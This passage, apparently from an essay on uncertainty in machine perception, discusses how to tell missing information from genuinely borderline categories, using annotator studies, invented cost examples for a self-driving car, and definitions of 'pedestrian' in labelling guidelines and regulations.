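The causes could be separated by varying image quality and closeness to the category boundary independently. One version would use five shapes, from a clear 4 through a midway shape to a clear 9, and show each at three levels of blur. Annotators would label a blurred image, then see the sharp version and label it again. Disagreement that disappears was due to missing information. Disagreement that remains may be due to a borderline case. With 100 annotators, the results might look like this invented example:

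| Shape | Labels for the blurred image | Entropy | Labels for the sharp image | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 4 | 60 for 4, 40 for 9 | 0.97 bits | 99 for 4, 1 for 9 | 0.08 bits |
| Midway | 50 for 4, 50 for 9 | 1.00 bits | 52 for 4, 48 for 9 | 1.00 bits |

The blurred images would be almost impossible to tell apart by the amount of disagreement. Researchers could then give the same images to networks and check whether any estimate differs between a blurred image of an unambiguous digit and a sharp image of a shape midway between two digits. They could also add unfamiliarity as a third factor by leaving some handwriting styles out of the training data.

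The experiment would need a control group that sees the same blurred image twice, because people change their answers even when the image stays the same. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), annotators sorted frames by how much clouds obscured the view. The annotator whose labels served as the reference relabelled 232 frames after three months and changed 54% of the labels. However, of the 161 frames that got a visibility class both times, 94% moved by at most one class.

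Annotators also need enough expertise, since their disagreement about a clear image does not prove that the case is borderline. In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), two experienced annotators sorted photographs that others had left unlabeled. They judged that 10.26% were unlabeled because of low resolution and 38.46% because the image, though clear, showed things that take an expert to tell apart. If an expert can tell which of two similar species a photograph shows, the case was unknown to the annotators, not borderline.

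Several studies have carried out parts of this design. In *Effects of Prior Knowledge on Decisions Made Under Perceptual vs. Categorical Uncertainty*, people classified distorted circles as smooth or bumpy. In one condition, the circles were in plain view and ranged from 4% to 22% distortion, with many in between. In the other, every circle had either 4% or 22% distortion, but visual noise made up 60% to 85% of the image. The experiment varied shape and noise separately and never combined an intermediate shape with noise.

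*Recurrent processes support a cascade of hierarchical decisions* is useful here because it measured visibility and identity separately. Eight people saw brief flashes of characters, some partway between two shapes, and answered with a single click on a disc. The click's distance from the centre showed how visible the character had been, and its direction showed what it was. Someone could therefore report a fully visible character that was between two shapes. However, the reported identities tended to fall into distinct categories, even though the shapes changed gradually.

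*A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen, 2026) is the closest study with realistic images. In it, 104 volunteers outlined the objects in photographs of five underwater scenes. Each scene came in three versions that differed only in whether the water was clear, cloudy or very cloudy. As the water became cloudier, people missed more objects, and in moderately cloudy water some outlined bright patches on a single rock as separate objects.

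Much of the disagreement remained when the water was clear. Of the 79 people who annotated clear images, 12 outlined the LEGO baseboard under the scene as an object, while one outlined only the largest rock. People also disagreed about whether the hole in a mug's handle was part of the mug. A clearer image would not settle whether a baseboard is an object of interest. But the instructions deliberately did not describe the objects to look for, so some of this disagreement comes from an incomplete task description rather than from the ordinary meaning of "object". Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the sources of disagreement without asking annotators for explanations.

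Their results also show that neither agreement among annotators nor their confidence reliably indicates the cause. In very cloudy water, nearly all the annotators sometimes missed the same object, so they agreed because they all lacked the same information. The annotators' stated confidence was weakly related to the accuracy of their outlines in clear and moderately cloudy water, and unrelated to it in very cloudy water.

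For pedestrians, *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) distinguishes images that are ambiguous because of low visibility from those that fall between the neighbouring classes "pedestrian" and "rider". It counts anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian. Under that rule, the person with the scooter is a pedestrian if their foot is touching the ground, which a better view could settle.

None of these studies varies both factors at once. A version for street scenes could use photographs of people at several stages of stepping off a scooter, with each stage shown in clear air and in several densities of fog. Fog is easy to grade, but closeness to the boundary of "pedestrian" is harder because speed, posture and the position of both feet may all matter. Researchers would first have to show people the clear-air photographs to find out which stages they disagree about, and could then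 add the fog.

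## What can more sensing, more data or a new definition resolve?

An engineer who knows why a verdict is inconclusive still has to decide how to respond. Taking another measurement, using a different sensor, collecting more training data, adding annotators and clarifying the definition each help in some cases but waste money in others.

### Six causes and their remedies

Dubois, Esteva and colleagues, in *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization*, describe six ways in which a yes-or-no classification can end up with a third group in the middle. They call everything in that group "borderline", even when the only problem is missing information, so the word covers both unknown and borderline cases in their paper. They list causes, not remedies, but the remedies follow fairly directly:

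| Scenario | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual predicate | A person 1.4 metres away is neither clearly near nor clearly not near | A decision about meaning |
| Ill-known boundary | A written rule separates vans from trucks, but a network has seen few vehicles close to the line | Training data from close to the line |
| Closeness to a boundary | Any speed above zero counts as moving, and a robot is moving very slowly | Nothing, because the case is settled |
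| Disagreeing agents | Annotators label the same clear picture differently | More annotators to measure the split, or a decision to end it |
| Ill-known object | A truck hides the kerb | Another measurement |
| Too few attributes | A person and a reflection in a shop window look the same to a camera | A new kind of sensor |

Dubois and colleagues suggest testing whether a predicate is gradual by putting "very" in front of it, which makes sense for "near" but not for "single". "Very pedestrian" makes no sense either, but they note that a word can fail the test and still be gradual. They also count everyday categories such as "bird" as gradual, because a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Similarly, someone walking is a more typical pedestrian than someone with one foot on a scooter. Dubois and colleagues see little sense in a numerical scale of "birdiness", which is a reason not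 to read a network's score of 0.5 as "half a pedestrian".

An ill-known boundary is sharp, but the person or machine applying it cannot locate it exactly. If a network has learned only a rough version of a rule that its developers could state, more labelled examples from close to the boundary would help. If epistemicists are right, the word "near" also has an ill-known boundary, but more examples would not help there because nobody knows the right labels for them.

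Closeness to a boundary is different because nothing is in doubt. Dubois and colleagues give the example of an exam marked from 0 to 20, with a pass mark of 10. A pupil with 10 has passed, although less convincingly than one with 17. The slow robot in Damera and colleagues' experiment is in the same position. Reporting the margin next to the verdict would keep anyone from mistaking its slowness for a sensor fault.

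The last two scenarios both call for more information, but of different kinds. The camera lacks a view of the kerb behind the truck, and a second picture from further along the street would supply it. The camera may already have a perfect view of the shop window, and another picture may look just as much like a person. A depth sensor adds an attribute that separates a reflection from a person. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule that annotators should ignore a figure on a reflective surface if no physical object corresponds to it in three-dimensional space, because reflections can make a car brake unnecessarily.

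A verdict can be inconclusive for several reasons at once. If someone in fog may have one foot on a scooter, getting a better view comes first, because it may show that there is no scooter and therefore no definition to settle.

### What more annotators can show

Suppose ten annotators each choose a cutoff distance below which a person counts as "near". Two choose 1.0 metres, three choose 1.4, three choose 1.6 and two choose 2.0. All agree that anyone closer than 1.0 metres is near and that anyone at 2.0 metres or more is not. Five of the ten call a person at 1.5 metres near. Dubois and colleagues use such shares as grades of membership, so "near" applies to this person to degree 0.5. Researchers can collect the shares by asking people for a cutoff or by asking them about one distance at a time. Both methods give the same shares if everyone answers consistently.

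Hiring more annotators makes the measured share more reliable. If the whole population is evenly split, a sample of ten will typically miss the true share by about 16 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 by about 1.6. The larger sample measures the disagreement more precisely but does not reduce it.

If the disputed range contains every distance on which at least two annotators disagree, adding an annotator can extend it but cannot shrink it. For example, an eleventh annotator who draws the line at 1.7 metres leaves the range unchanged, and one who draws it at 2.3 metres extends it. Dubois and colleagues note that in extreme cases no value remains that everyone accepts.

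The map is still useful to a designer choosing a definition. A line at 1.0 metres would contradict eight of the ten annotators about a person 1.2 metres away, and the designer may want to know that before choosing it.

It also helps to keep each annotator's answers. When a person moves from 1.3 to 1.5 metres away, no annotator with a fixed cutoff for "near" accepts the formula "not near, then near". But two of the ten annotators say "not near" at 1.3 metres and five say "near" at 1.5, so someone who had only those shares and took the smaller one would give the formula a degree of 0.2. Dubois and colleagues consider it most faithful to the annotators to apply the logic to each annotator's answers first and then average the results.

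### When is another look worth the cost?

One could object that the distinction between unknown and borderline cases seems to make no practical difference, because a cautious car stops whenever the verdict is inconclusive, whether the cause is a parked truck or a scooter.

The objection omits a third option, which is to look again before deciding whether to stop or drive on. Cases B, C and E show the difference this option makes. In case B, the person is certainly borderline near. In case C, the person could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6 metres away. In case E, the person is in one of two doorways, one clearly near and the other clearly not. Suppose that stopping carries a penalty of 4, that looking carries a penalty of 1 and always reveals the exact distance, and that the car may drive on without penalty only if the person is clearly not near.

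A car that looks first always pays 1. It pays another 4 unless the person turns out to be clearly not near. The probability of having to stop is therefore Lawry's upper belief that the person is near:

| Case | Upper belief | Stop at once | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 + 4 × 1 = 5 |
| C | 0.714 | 4 | 1 + 4 × 0.714 = 3.86 |
| E | 0.5 | 4 | 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 |

If the three cases are equally common, the average penalty is 4 for a car that never looks and 3.95 for a car that always looks. With only one inconclusive verdict from the monitor, the car has no basis for treating the cases differently, so looking reduces its average penalty by about 1% at best. A car that stops at once in case B and looks first in the other two has an average penalty of 3.62, almost 10% less than if it never looked. The distinction therefore changes what the car does before stopping in case B, although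 the objector is right that it ends up stopping there either way.

With these costs, looking first is worthwhile whenever the probability that the person is clearly not near exceeds one quarter. In case C, that probability is 0.286, just above the threshold. If distances near the middle of its range are more likely, as in the earlier variation with a peak at 1.55 metres, the probability falls to 0.163 and the expected cost of looking first is 4.35. The verdict set shows that looking could help, but the car needs the probabilities to work out whether it is worthwhile.

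The objector is right that the car does not strictly need the labels "unknown" and "borderline", because the upper belief is enough for its decision. In case D, where the distance is between 1.7 and 2.3 metres, the person may be borderline near or clearly not near. If all distances are equally likely, looking first costs 3, as in case E. But a monitor must separate the borderline outcomes from the others to calculate the upper belief.

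Real sensors sometimes fail. Suppose a look reveals the distance with probability r, and the car stops if the look fails. In case E, looking first then has an expected loss of 5 − 2r, which is below 4 only if the look works more than half the time. In case C, the look would have to work more than 87.5% of the time.

The saving also depends on the share of borderline cases. Compared with always looking, the selective car saves 1 in every borderline case like B, because it skips the look. If borderline cases make up a third of the inconclusive verdicts, the average saving is 0.33 per inconclusive verdict, and if there are none, it is zero.

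### Looking for too long and giving up too soon

A car that mistakes case B for an unknown case incurs a penalty of 5 instead of 4 if it looks once. If it is programmed to keep looking until the verdict is definite, it will never move, and each further look will add 1 to the penalty.

The car should stop looking once the measured range lies entirely inside the disputed range. In case B, the person is between 1.3 and 1.5 metres away and every distance from 1.0 to 2.0 metres is disputed, so a more precise measurement would not help. This rule is better than counting failed attempts, because a camera may fail ten times in the dark to show something that a lamp would reveal at once.

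The opposite mistake adds the same loss in this example, since a car that treats case E as borderline stops and incurs a loss of 4 instead of 3. But this mistake may last longer, because it removes the reason to improve the car's perception. Suppose a manufacturer's night camera shows people in dark clothing badly, and its log lists them as "borderline pedestrians". Someone who relied on the log would ask for a new definition of "pedestrian" when the car needs a new camera. Excluding dim figures from the definition would reduce the number of borderline entries in the log without making the car safer.

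According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Israel Scheffler held that appeals to meaning never end an inquiry, and his moral was "Never give up!" One example is the question of where a snake's tail begins, which can be settled by looking at the rib cage. Another is whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat, which many physicists stopped asking after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate.

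The encyclopedia also notes that nobody pursues all the inquiries Scheffler refused to close, and a car in traffic cannot. The car can stop looking when more precision would not change its verdict, but its engineers can review the recording later without a time limit. They might show it to people who know more about scooters, or look for a measurement that nobody had thought relevant. It seems reasonable to ask anyone who files a case as borderline to record what the sensors measured, how large the error was and which word caused the difficulty. Somebody else can then check whether that word really was the cause.

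### Settling a case by definition

If a verdict is inconclusive because a word is vague, someone can define the word precisely. Once "near" means "closer than 1.4 metres", every exact distance is either near or not near.

However, it is the answer to a different question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a riddle: if someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, have they decapitated him? One speaker could define "decapitate" as "remove a head" and answer yes, and another could define it as "make headless" and answer no, but neither would have discovered anything about decapitation as people ordinarily use the word. Likewise, a monitor with the new definition reports whether someone is closer than 1.4 metres. If it reports only that nobody was "near", a reader who doesn't know the definition may take that to mean more than the monitor checked.

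A sharp definition can also create work for the sensors. The table shows what the car would do under three definitions if it always took the cheapest permitted option, with the costs as before and all distances within a range equally likely:

| "Near" means closer than | Case B | Case C | Case E | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | drive on, 0 | look first, 1.95 | look first, 3 | 1.65 |
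| 1.4 m | look first, 3 | look first, 2.71 | look first, 3 | 2.90 |
| 2.0 m | stop, 4 | look first, 3.86 | look first, 3 | 3.62 |

With a limit of 1.4 metres, case B changes from borderline to unknown, because the person is somewhere between 1.3 and 1.5 metres away. A better rangefinder would not have helped before, but it would now show whether the person is near. A limit of 2.0 metres has the same drawbacks as the selective car, because that car already treated every borderline case as near.

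The limit of 1.0 metres gives by far the lowest penalty, but the penalty covers only the car's stops and looks. The car would now pass the person standing 1.3 metres away without stopping, and the calculation doesn't show whether that is safe. Whoever chooses the limit needs a separate argument about speeds and braking distances, and is responsible for the result. An engineer who openly redefines "near" still has to defend the exact cut-off, although according to the encyclopedia a speaker who openly departs from ordinary usage in conversation does not.

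Philosophers judge ways of sharpening a word by their simplicity, by how much ordinary usage they preserve and by how fruitful they are. These standards can conflict. The 2024 rule that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian is simple and settles the case of the person with the scooter. But taken literally, it switches someone riding a kick scooter from rider to pedestrian each time they push off, which would be awkward for a system that predicts people's paths from their class.

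Peng and colleagues put speed first. Their worked example is an emergency braking system, and it includes these rules:

- A pedestrian is a live person on foot, including anyone pushing a bike or scooter.
- A rider is anyone on a bike, e-scooter or skateboard.
- A person in a wheelchair is a rider with an extra "wheelchair" label, because wheelchair users usually move more slowly than other riders.

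Many people would call someone in a wheelchair a pedestrian, so the third rule departs somewhat from ordinary usage and adds a label to recover the information about speed. Peng and colleagues also require each detailed rule to have a rationale and a test of whether annotators have followed it. The leader of the data team owns the definitions and must approve any change. Every batch of labels records the version of the rules used, and a major new version requires retraining all active annotators. If a label later turns out to have mattered in an accident, investigators could find out how "pedestrian" was defined at the time and who had approved the definition.

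Even these rules do not clearly cover the person with one foot on the scooter, who is partly on foot and partly on a vehicle. Annotators have to flag ambiguous frames, and engineers discuss them with the annotation company in a weekly call. Peng and colleagues had also demonstrated the proposal only on a simplified case and had not yet used it in a working annotation project.

Their example suggests a way around the problem. It requires annotators to find more than 99% of all road users, but only 95% precision in telling pedestrians from riders. If the purpose of the car's rule is to avoid hitting people, the rule could be that no *road user* may be within two metres of the moving car. The person with the scooter is a road user in either class, so the car no longer has to determine whether they are a pedestrian. This too changes the requirement, since the car must also keep its distance from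 cyclists.

### Unclear concepts in perception safety

Safety researchers have recognised for some time that a definition can be a source of uncertainty in its own right. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, list seven factors that affect how far one can trust a perception system built with machine learning. They recommend assessing all seven during development, and four of them again while the car is in use:

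| Factor | Source of the uncertainty | Assess in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | People interpret the definition differently | no |
| Development coverage | Training and test data miss relevant situations | no |
| Situation | Distance, darkness or an obstacle hides the object | yes |
| Sensor | Resolution, noise or placement limits what the car receives | yes |
| Labelling | Labellers disagree or make mistakes | no |
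| Model | It is unclear what the network has learned | yes |
| Operational domain | The road differs from the training data | yes |

The hidden kerb belongs under "situation" and the person with the scooter under "concept". This is close to the distinction between unknown and borderline, but conceptual uncertainty is broader because it also includes cases where two people may read a definition differently because one has misunderstood it. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither inside a vehicle nor a rider. The definition does not settle whether someone with one foot on a scooter is a rider, or perhaps whether someone on the kerb is "within a road".

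They propose measuring conceptual uncertainty through expert review or through statistics on how often labellers disagree. But they note that labellers also disagree because of poor visibility, sensor limits and accidental mistakes, so the statistics alone cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the concept. This may be why they also suggest asking labellers for feedback. Their plan also leaves a gap for runtime monitors, because it assesses the concept only during development. If nobody thought of a scooter then, nothing in the moving car would indicate that the definition does not settle how to classify one.

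Some writing about uncertain specifications doesn't separate the wording from the evidence. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey from November 2026, describes its category of "safety/specification uncertainty" as reduced confidence about whether a system meets its requirements, particularly when the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous. This description fits the truck, but the evidence about the person with the scooter is complete.

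Companies that label driving data regularly run into unclear concepts. For two studies, researchers in Sweden interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research organisations. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports uncertainty about whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One expert said of unusual cases that "the more you try to pin them down", the more exceptions appear. Another thought it contradictory to ask for guidelines that are both concise and complete. The experts recommended revising the rules repeatedly, consulting specialists about unclear cases and recording which version of the rules applied to each batch.

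The second study, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), sorts annotation errors into 18 types. One interviewee said that guidelines had not strictly defined which pedestrians were "relevant", and that annotators interpreted the word differently. Another complained about guidelines that were 140 pages long. Saeeda and colleagues classify disagreement between annotators as a consistency error and often trace it to vague instructions. This is sensible for a labelling project, where everyone should follow the same rule. But if the rule doesn't cover a case, correcting one of two annotators amounts to adding a rule, which would be better written down so that the next annotator can follow it.

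Recent standards leave much of this to developers. In *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), the International Organization for Standardization explains that it cannot give detailed requirements because the applications vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. It concentrates on helping each project argue that its own system is safe, and includes guidance on refining safety requirements to manage uncertainty. Under this approach, a developer who needs a sharp definition of "pedestrian" has to justify it as part of that argument.

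Regulators face the same kind of choice. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A month earlier, experts were still discussing what counts as an "other road user". According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals. The draft already described the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. But some experts considered the definition critical and asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question to a meeting in July.

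No sensor could settle whether someone on a scooter counts as a "pedestrian". Replacing "pedestrian" with "road user" settles that case, but the broader term has unclear cases too.

The regulators are also preparing a guidance document that sets the text of the rules beside explanations and examples (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*). A later proposal (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*) would add "animals, or other road users" to an example of what a car may encounter. The phrase naturally reads as counting animals as road users, but it would appear only in the guidance, not in the definition.
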